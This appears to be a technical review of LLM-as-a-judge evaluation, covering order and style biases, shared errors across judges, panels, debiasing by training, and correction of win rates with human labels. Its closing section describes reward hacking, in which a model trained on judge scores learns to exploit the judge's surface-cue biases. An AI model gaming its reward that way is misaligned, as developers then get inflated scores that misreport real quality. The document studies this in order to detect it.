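*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) examines two ways to upgrade a judge. It compares four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four datasets, including LLMBar and a sample of Chatbot Arena votes.

Moving from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B was the only upgrade whose gain remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. It raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62% and also helped on the Arena sample. The 32B model reached 68% on LLMBar, but on PandaLM, a dataset of general preference comparisons, it scored 77% and the smallest model scored 78%. No upgrade between MiniMax releases made a reliable difference on any dataset.

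Among these eight judges, those with higher accuracy on LLMBar tended to change fewer verdicts after an order swap (correlation −0.957). This is strong evidence of a link within this group but weaker evidence about judges in general, because the eight models come from just two families. The 95% interval would be about −0.99 to −0.78 if the models were independent observations, but different sizes and releases of the same model are not independent.

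Part of the correlation also follows from the way the two quantities work. When a judge changes its preferred answer after a swap, it is right in one order and wrong in the other. Let f be the share of pairs on which this happens and a the accuracy on the remaining pairs. Accuracy averaged over both orders is then

(1 − f) · a + ½ · f.

If a judge's accuracy on the pairs it judges consistently (a) stays at 90%, reducing the share of pairs on which its verdict changes with order (f) from 0.32 to 0.13 raises its overall accuracy from 77% to 85%. The correlation therefore cannot show that general ability causes the fall in order bias.

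The strongest judges in this group still responded to cues. MiniMax M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts after an order swap, but much of that may be noise. Yang and colleagues don't subtract the changes that repetition alone would cause, and Norman and colleagues found that the same model changed 11% to 12% of its verdicts on repetition. Adding harmless padding changed roughly 13% of verdicts for the MiniMax models, compared with 55% for the smallest Qwen model.

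### Whether errors follow the judge or the item

Average failure rates don't show whether judges fail on the same items. If two judges each change 10 of 100 verdicts, they might change the same ten or have none in common. The overlap determines how much an evaluator can gain by adding a second judge.

Lukassen and colleagues answer this with a model that first accounts for the judge and the type of cue. The individual prompt then explains about 40% of the remaining variation in changed verdicts: 38% for the decision models and 42% for the LLM judges of 2026. If σ² is the variance between prompts on the log-odds scale, this share is

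σ² / (σ² + π²/3),

where π²/3 is the variance the logistic model assigns to everything else. A share of 40% corresponds to a σ of about 1.5. For a judge that changes its verdict on 10% of typical prompts, a prompt one standard deviation more troublesome would raise that chance to about 33%.

Prompts that are difficult for one kind of judge also tend to be difficult for the other, with a correlation of 0.95 between their prompt effects. This doesn't mean that the two kinds of judge agree on 95% of verdicts. The errors also can't be divided into 40% due to the item and 60% due to the judge, because the remaining variation includes chance, and differences in average sensitivity between judges were removed beforehand.

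How often judges make the same errors depends heavily on the cue. When an emotional tone changes one 2026 LLM judge's verdict, it changes another's in 81% of cases, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stays the same. For order swaps, the figures are 14% and 9%. Tone therefore seems to be a property of the answers that all these judges react to, while the few remaining order effects look random or specific to the judge. The decision models, which have a clear order bias, share more of their order flips (32% against 14%). Some pairs of answers are probably so close that almost any position preference decides the verdict.

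The decision models' probabilities support this explanation for most cues. With two tests left out, 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. The two exceptions, emotional tone and a citation on the better answer, overturned even confident verdicts. Well-calibrated judges, whose stated confidence matches how often they are right, were not reliably less biased.

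Judges also share mistakes when nobody has added a cue. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had two decision models and three of the cheaper LLM judges apply individual criteria to answers from seven public benchmarks, with 5,003 verdicts per judge. They then checked how often the LLM judges shared each decision model's most confident errors.

Cheaper LLM judges from three companies repeated the confident errors of the decision model Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. Rao and Callison-Burch estimate that the rate would have been about 50% if the errors were independent, based on how often each judge gives the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. For Perplexity Decider's confident errors, the rate was 87%, compared with an estimated 48%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated 95% of Jev's confident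 errors, and the cheaper models repeated 97% when asked to reason harder.

Some of these shared errors may not be real errors. On the benchmarks with several human raters, the raters had disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 items where Jev made its most confident mistakes. If two raters give an essay a 3 and a 4 and the researchers round the average up, five judges that all choose 3 will all be counted wrong. Shared mistakes are clearest on items where the raters were unanimous, and this sample has only ten. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria, which would be a fault in the task.

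### How shared errors shrink a panel

A panel of judges works best when its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of n judges has an error with variance σ² on an item, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is

(σ² / n) · (1 + (n − 1) · r).

An average of m independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges to which the panel is equivalent:

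m = n / (1 + (n − 1) · r).

Nine judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8r) = 1.8 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/r, which is 2.

| Error correlation | 3 judges count as | 5 judges count as | 9 judges count as | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
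| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The formula covers only errors that vary from item to item around an average of zero, not a constant error that all the judges share. If every judge adds 0.3 points for a confident tone, a panel of any size will too, even if the judges' other errors are independent.

The formula applies to averages, but many panels take a majority vote. Yang and colleagues model that case by giving each item its own probability that a vote is correct, drawn from a beta distribution whose spread depends on the error correlation. If each vote is right 80% of the time, five independent votes produce a correct majority 94% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, the figure is only 81%, because on most items the votes are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

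### What panels have achieved

Yang and colleagues formed panels by asking the same judge up to five times, increasing the randomness of its replies. On LLMBar, the error correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Qwen3 1.7B was right in 46.3% of cases with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Predictions from the formula for independent votes differed from the panels' observed accuracy by a median of 8 points on LLMBar and 9 on PandaLM. With the corrected formula, the median difference was less than a point.

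Repeating one judge is a weak test of panels because it can only average out that judge's noise. Panels of models from different families are more informative, and they also did worse than independent errors would predict. Their mistakes were therefore not independent when all the models received the same prompt.

Letting judges debate had larger effects, but these may come from the stronger judge. When Qwen3 4B debated with GLM-5.1 on LLMBar, the accuracy of the pair's decision rose by 24 points from the first round to the last, reaching 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 alone scores 90.0%. The program also recorded an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A and did not log how often this happened, so some of the improvement may come from later rounds replacing these default votes with real ones.

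Rao and Callison-Burch tested panels of one decision model and three LLM judges, taking the median verdict. No panel was reliably more accurate than its best member in any condition. They also tried a cascade, in which a decision model settles the items it is confident about and passes the rest to an LLM judge. This cut the cost by more than half on most test sets. But with one of the cheaper models as the second judge, the cascade beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the confidence threshold was chosen using the human labels. A cascade can only be more accurate than its second judge if the first judge is right on some items that the second would get wrong, and there were few such items when the decision model Jev went first.

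Comparing a panel with its best member is a demanding test, because an evaluator often doesn't know in advance which member that is. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate of the three LLM judges on a set of assistant replies, at 55% against 39% for GPT-5.6 Luna. On chemistry answers, Gemini was the least accurate, at 76% against Luna's 78%. An evaluator without labels for the task could use a panel to guard against picking the wrong judge, even if the panel is never more accurate than its best member.

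*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) proposed panels of smaller models from different vendors, partly to reduce bias and partly to cut cost. The later results don't refute the idea that this variety reduces biases that differ between judges. If one member of a three-judge panel favours its own family by 0.6 points and the other two are neutral, the panel's average favours that family by only 0.2.

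Reactions to fake citations in the October study show that averaging judges' verdicts can either cancel a bias or preserve it. A fake citation on the worse answer raised that answer's share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts by 12 points and lowered its share of GPT-4o's by 13, so averaging the two would have cancelled almost the whole effect. The same citation lowered the answer's share by 14 to 36 points among the five judges of 2026, so averaging them would still leave a drop of about 23 points, even though they come from four different developers.

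## Designing an evaluation that does not reward surface features

Newer judges and larger panels still react to some surface cues, so an evaluator has to plan for the biases that remain. One strategy is to keep the judge and correct its verdicts by changing the prompt, training the judge or adjusting the scores afterwards. The length adjustment by Dubois and colleagues is an example. The other strategy is to leave less to judgement by having programs mark whatever they can check, experts supply reference answers, and people grade the rest. Feuer and colleagues took this approach in building SOS-Bench from tests with known answers.

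The two strategies differ in how they handle questions that have no checkable answer. A letter of condolence has no answer key, so a benchmark of checkable tasks leaves out such requests and measures something narrower than helpfulness. Human graders can cover them, but they cost more and have their own length preference. An evaluator can combine the strategies. If programs mark 60 of 100 questions and judges mark the rest, a cue that adds five points to the score on the judged questions adds only two to the overall score.

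### Remedies for each level

| Level | Remedy | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Show each pair in both orders | Twice as many judgements | Small leads still shrink, and the longer answer is still longer |
| Judge | Hide model names and use a judge unrelated to the candidates | Fewer judges to choose from | A preference for familiar writing |
| Candidate | Give all answers the same formatting | Loss of headings and lists that help readers | Length, tone and citations |
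| Candidate | Adjust scores for length and style | Many comparisons and a statistical model | Cues missing from the model, and a risk of subtracting quality |
| Task | Replace broad criteria with narrow ones | Time to write and test them | Leniency, and any merit the criteria omit |
| Task | Supply reference answers | Expert time | Mistakes in the references |

Telling the judge to ignore a cue is easy but unreliable, as Lukassen and colleagues found with answer order in the decision models.

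Narrow criteria make surface features less likely to affect a judge's score. In the wine stain example, an evaluator could replace "Which answer is more helpful?" with "Does the answer warn against drying the shirt before the stain is gone?" Thirty words about the popularity of red wine should earn no credit under the second question, but neither will a useful tip that no criterion covers. A judge can also still score its own answers too generously under narrow criteria, as Pombal and colleagues found with requirements that a program could check.

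### Nine strategies on the same judges

In April 2026, Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, using the five judges from his tests of length and formatting. He gave each judge the same 400 MT-Bench comparisons and about 200 LLMBar pairs. The baseline was a short prompt for a verdict with reasons.

One study tested eight strategies. The first had the judge compare the answers in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. The second gave the judge a rubric with five broad criteria, and the third told it to reason step by step. A fourth put the rubric and the step-by-step instruction into one prompt and ran it in both orders. The other four were running the same judge at three levels of randomness, using a panel of judges from different model families, providing reference answers, and using a fuller combination of strategies.

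The table shows agreement with the labels under the baseline prompt, then the change in percentage points with three of the alternatives.

| Judge | MT-Bench baseline | Swap | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar baseline | Swap | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | 83.5% | −7.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | +0.8 | +7.2 | +11.5 | 74.0% | −4.0 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
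| GPT-4o | 65.0% | +1.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | 73.4% | −11.1 | +3.0 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | +3.0 | +1.0 | +4.5 | 66.5% | −6.5 | +4.0 | −13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | +4.7 | +2.0 | +7.5 | 80.0% | −1.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 |

On MT-Bench, the combined strategy clearly helped Claude and Flash and probably helped Llama. Soumik is inconsistent about whether two or three improvements remain significant after correcting for 20 tests. His p-values support three: the combined strategy for Claude and for Flash, and reasoning for Claude.

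He mainly recommends Flash with the combined strategy, which reached 71.0% agreement at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Claude reached 69.5% at roughly 15 times the price. The gap of six comparisons in 400 is too small to show that Flash is the better judge, but there is no sign that paying more produced better verdicts.

The strategy that did best on MT-Bench lowered Llama's score on LLMBar by 13 points. Soumik advises against order swaps on tests like LLMBar because they lowered every judge's score there, significantly for three of the five. He reports losses of up to 13 points in the text, but his table shows 1.5 to 11.1.

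Much of this loss probably comes from the scoring rule. Every LLMBar pair has a winner, so a tie always counts as wrong. When the judge's two verdicts on a pair conflict, a single reading is right about half the time, but the swap records a tie. If this happens on a share f of pairs, the swap lowers accuracy by about f/2. GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points would then mean conflicts on about 22% of pairs. Counting each conflict as half right would remove the expected loss, so the result is a better argument against this tie rule than against order swaps. Ties don't explain all of the losses, because Llama also lost 8 points with the rubric alone.

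Higher agreement with people didn't always mean less bias. The combined strategy gave Claude its largest gain on MT-Bench, but it also raised Claude's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning alone lowered that preference to 0.49, and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. No strategy reduced the preference for length in every judge.

### Reasoning first, or reading the probabilities

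Soumik recommends step-by-step reasoning as the default for an unfamiliar judge. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that reasoning often made scores worse when judges scored each answer and the researchers used the probabilities the judges assigned to the possible scores. When judges named a winner, as Soumik's did, reasoning usually helped in this study too, so the two results are compatible.

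Suppose a judge gives one answer an 8 with probability 0.55 and a 7 with probability 0.45, and gives another an 8 with probability 0.90 and a 7 with probability 0.10. The answers tie on the most likely score, which is 8 for both, but their mean scores are 7.55 and 7.90. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, its most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean picked the right answer in 72% of those ties. Across all formats, models and test sets, the mean was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases.

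Reasoning before scoring concentrates the judge's probabilities on one score, which removes the information that a mean score would use. With mean scores, Llama 3.1 8B was right on 79.3% of RewardBench pairs without reasoning and 72.7% with it. Evaluators can use mean scores only if the judge's provider reveals the probabilities. Mean scores will also pick up slight preferences for a surface feature that whole-number scores often hide.

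### Training a judge to ignore cues

Zhou and colleagues tried to remove biases from the judge itself. They started with existing preference pairs and had GPT-4o write new, worse answers, each with a subtle error and a prominent cue such as a confident tone. For biases involving answer order and claimed popularity, they edited the prompt instead. GPT-4o then checked that the original better answer was still better, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% of examples that failed.

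Two human annotators found the original order of quality intact in 96 of 100 examples. This is better evidence that the check is sound than the 83.7% agreement the paper cites between GPT-4o and a second checking model, because two checkers that each kept 88% of examples at random would agree on 79%.

The LLM judge first learned to imitate GPT-4o's written reasoning on 100 examples of each bias type. It then practised by reinforcement learning, earning 1 for a correct verdict and losing 0.5 for a badly formatted one. For reward models, the researchers minimised the loss

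L = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ].

Here s⁺ is the score of the better answer, the sum runs over the scores s⁻ of all the worse answers, and τ is a constant set to 0.5. If the better answer scores 2, a plain wrong answer scores 1 and a confident wrong answer scores 2, the loss is 0.76. Lowering the confident wrong answer's score to 1 reduces the loss to 0.24, so training pushes that score down.

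The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B by their bias rate on JudgeBiasBench (the share of correct verdicts that a cue overturns) and their accuracy.

| Judge | Training examples | Bias rate | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% | 37.1% |
| LLM judge | Ordinary pairs | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% |
| LLM judge | Pairs with cues added | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% |
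| Reward model | Ordinary pairs | 30.4% | 74.3% | 58.4% | 62.3% |
| Reward model | Pairs with cues added | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 58.3% |

Adding cues to the training examples cut the bias rate by about half for the LLM judge and by more for the reward model. It also lowered both models' scores on JudgeBench by about four points, or about 14 of the benchmark's 350 items. Adding more of these examples did not help. With as many of them as ordinary pairs, the LLM judge's bias rate was 11.9% and its agreement on RewardBench fell from 79.7% to 75.2%.

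The accuracy columns suggest that the judges learned to penalise cues rather than ignore them. A judge that ignored a cue would be about equally accurate with and without it, but both trained judges became five points more accurate when the cue was present. The stylistic cues in the training data appeared on worse answers, so treating confident answers as wrong was a useful rule. JudgeBiasBench also puts those cues on worse answers, so it would reward the same rule. Zhou and colleagues' filtering of the test pairs could explain some of the rise, but the judges trained without cues became less accurate on those pairs. Adding the cues to the better answers would show whether the trained judges now mark down good answers for sounding confident.

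In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge in three stages. It learned first to apply a stated rubric, then to prefer unbiased judgements when answers varied in order, length or formatting, and finally to make its scores and pairwise verdicts consistent. Agreement with human labels on the PandaLM test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the second stage, agreement reached 75.7%, so debiasing added only about one percentage point.

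FairJudge's scores and pairwise verdicts matched on 65.5% of items, up from 60.6% for the model it started from, but still conflicted on about a third. The published results don't show how often an added cue changes its verdicts, and agreement is a poor substitute for that measurement, as Claude's markdown preference showed. The preferred judgements in the second stage also came from a stronger judge, and FairJudge may have learned that judge's biases.

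Neither study tests cues that were absent from training. A comparison by Zhou and colleagues suggests the benefit carries over poorly to such cues. They trained the same reward model, with the same simpler loss, on two kinds of additional examples. OffsetBias, an older collection of attractive answers with serious errors, lowered the bias rate from 33.3% to 29.6%. Examples written for the twelve tested biases lowered it to 14.4%. A direct test would train a judge on eleven of the biases, measure the twelfth, and repeat this until each bias had been left out once.

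### Correcting a win rate with human labels

A calibration sample lets an evaluator correct the final score without changing the judge. People label some of the comparisons, and the labels give s and t, the shares of true wins and true losses that the judge recognises. Solving the earlier formula for the true win rate gives

p = (w + t − 1) / (s + t − 1),

where w is the win rate the judge reports.

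This correction fixes the ranking in the earlier example, where a polished candidate wrongly ranked above a plain one. It requires separate error rates for each candidate.

| Candidate | s | t | Reported | Corrected with its own rates | Corrected with pooled rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Polished | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.6075 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Pooling the two candidates' labels gives s = t = 0.825. The pooled correction keeps the wrong order and widens the polished candidate's false lead from 12 points to 18, because it assumes that the judge shrinks every lead by the same factor and so doesn't remove the judge's bias toward the polished candidate. Using error rates from a public benchmark, or from an older version of a candidate, can cause the same problem.

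The corrected figure is also less precise than the reported one. With N verdicts from the judge, and a separate labelled sample containing n₁ true wins and n₀ true losses, its variance is approximately

[ w(1 − w)/N + p² · s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)² · t(1 − t)/n₀ ] / (s + t − 1)².

Suppose the judge gives 1,000 verdicts on each candidate and people label another 200 comparisons for each. The plain candidate's corrected win rate then has a 95% margin of 9.5 points. If the evaluator treated s and t as known exactly, the margin would appear to be 4.8. The plain candidate's corrected lead is 5 points, with an interval from −8 to +18. The correction puts the candidates in the right order, but the interval includes zero, so the order can't be confirmed from these data. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate intervals that include the error in both the labels and the verdicts, and they propose a way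 to divide the labelling effort.

A poor judge can make the correction useless because dividing by s + t − 1 magnifies every error. Fiedler measured s + t − 1 at 0.09 for Mistral Large on Gemma 3's biology answers, which would multiply the errors by 11.

### How many labels a judge can save

In this example, the 200 labels alone give the plain candidate's win rate with a margin of error of 6.8 points, compared with 9.5 for the corrected verdicts. The correction formula uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not as direct evidence of the win rate.

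A better estimate starts from the labels and uses the judge to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

p = H + λ · (W − W_H).

H is the candidate's win rate according to people, W_H is its win rate according to the judge on the same comparisons, and W is its win rate according to the judge on the unlabelled comparisons. The weight λ is larger when the judge's verdicts follow the human labels closely. Suppose people favour the plain candidate in 62% of the labelled comparisons, while the judge favours it in 52% of the labelled comparisons and 49% of the unlabelled ones. The labelled questions probably suited this candidate slightly better, so with λ = 0.52 the estimate falls from 62% to 60.4%, with a margin of error of 5.5 points.

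Even unlimited verdicts can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. For the two candidates in the example, ρ² is 0.41 and 0.44. Establishing a 5-point lead would take at least 750 labels per candidate without the judge and about 430 with unlimited verdicts. Both figures assume separate questions for each candidate, and using the same questions for both would usually lower them. A judge with s and t of 0.95 would have a ρ² of 0.80 for the plain candidate, so it could reduce the labels needed for that candidate by up to 80%.

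Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the candidate, no correction of this kind can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. This affects anyone testing a new model that may be better than every available judge. It also strengthens the case for reference answers, since a reliable reference can make a judge more accurate than its own knowledge would allow.

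### Estimating the biases together with the result

Many corrections estimate a bias first and then subtract it as if its size were certain. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, instead estimates the biases and the candidates' performance in one model. It uses Bayesian generalised linear models, a family of regressions that can handle both scores and pairwise verdicts. For pairwise verdicts, a model of this kind could be

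log-odds that judge j picks X over Y = θ_X − θ_Y + b_j + β_j · ΔL + γ_j · F.

The θ terms are the candidates' strengths, b_j is the judge's bias towards X's position, and ΔL is how much longer X's answer is than Y's. F is 1 if only X belongs to the judge's family, −1 if only Y does, and 0 otherwise. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and uses the verdicts to narrow it.

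The advantage is that the result reflects uncertainty about the bias. Suppose X leads by 0.40 logits with a standard error of 0.10, and its greater length accounts for an estimated 0.18 of that. Treating the 0.18 as exact and subtracting it leaves a lead of 0.22 with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.42, so X seems to be ahead. If the length effect has a standard error of 0.08 and the two errors are independent, the interval widens to −0.03 to 0.47 and the comparison is undecided.

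Human grades can go into the same model. If people also favour longer answers, but less than the judge does, the difference between the two length terms shows how much of the judge's preference for length goes beyond theirs. The evaluator can also set the judge's length term to the human value and calculate how the verdicts would change, without rerunning the judge.

The paper demonstrates the method on simulated examples. Simulations can show that the method recovers biases when verdicts follow the assumed model, but real judges' verdicts may not. If the model has no term for a cue, such as a confident tone, its estimate of the candidate's strength will include the cue's effect.

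### A procedure for comparing two models

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether model X or model Y gives better answers to customers' questions.

1. Write the criteria before anyone reads the answers, and decide how ties will count. Leave to a program whatever it can check, and write reference answers for questions with a definite solution.
2. Have both models answer the same questions under the same instructions. Then measure how their answers differ in length, formatting, citations and tone, because these differences show which cues could favour one model.
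3. Audit the judge with those cues. Add each cue to X's answer and then to Y's, send every original prompt twice, and subtract the changes that repetition alone produces. Include a harmless edit as a control, like the "software engineer" note that Lukassen and colleagues used. If 5% of verdicts change on repetition and 15% with the cue, it takes roughly 270 items to establish that the excess is above 5 points.
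4. If the judge fails the audit, change the prompt or the judge and run the audit again. Otherwise, judge every pair in both orders with the model names hidden, and keep both verdicts.
5. Draw a random sample of the comparisons and have at least two people label each one. They should see neither the model names nor the judge's verdicts, and they should be able to call a tie.
6. Combine the labels with the verdicts. In a direct comparison, s is the share of X's true wins that the judge recognises and t is the share of Y's, so favouritism towards X tends to raise s and lower t. These rates belong to this pair of models and may not suit a third.
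7. Report the win rate before and after correction with its interval, along with s, t, the number of labels, the share of conflicts, the tie rule, and the exact judge and prompt. If the winner depends on the tie rule, say so.

Norman and colleagues propose a shorter validation protocol with five checks. The first three are to report a chance-corrected statistic such as kappa, measure position bias by showing the judge the answers in both orders, and repeat the test at least three times with the judge's randomness set to zero and without reusing stored replies. The fourth is to use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. The fifth is to confirm that position bias is below 0.10 whenever repeatability is above 0.95.

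The protocol, especially its fourth check, is useful for choosing a judge. By kappa, Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranks 17th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. The fifth check is harder to justify as written, because a position bias above 0.10 is also a problem in a less repeatable judge.

A judge can pass all five checks and still reward surface features, because order is the only cue the checks test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest position bias of the 21 judges but the strongest preference for markdown of Soumik's five judges. The protocol does not measure the judge's error rate on each candidate separately, so it cannot detect a judge that is accurate overall but favours one of the two candidates. An evaluator could use the protocol to shortlist judges and then follow the longer procedure for the comparison itself.

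### When the score is also a training reward

Developers also use judges' scores as rewards, which train a model to produce answers that score well. Training needs a reward for each answer, and a correction from a calibration sample can't fix those individual rewards. It can show that a win rate is 6 points too high, but not which answers received undeserved credit.

A modest bias matters more when a developer repeatedly picks the highest-scoring answers. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question. Their quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and a surface feature independently adds variation to the judge's scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. On average, the highest-scoring answer will score 1.97 points above the mean, with 1.58 points from quality and 0.39 from the surface feature. If the standard deviation of quality is only 0.25 points, the surface feature accounts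 for 80% of the winner's advantage. A bias that rarely changed a ranking could therefore have a large effect on what the model learns from the selected answers.

Zhou and colleagues warn that models may learn to exploit a judge's biases, which researchers call reward hacking. But if a judge trained with their remedy penalises confident answers and citations, a model may learn to hedge and leave out useful sources.

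Training also makes earlier measurements out of date. As the model's style changes, the judge's error rates on its answers may change too, and the model may start to use cues the audit did not cover. Developers need to label fresh answers at intervals and repeat the audit. They also need tests not used in training, such as checkable tasks, human grades and an unrelated judge. If the reward keeps rising while results on those tests stay flat, the model is probably exploiting the judge's errors.
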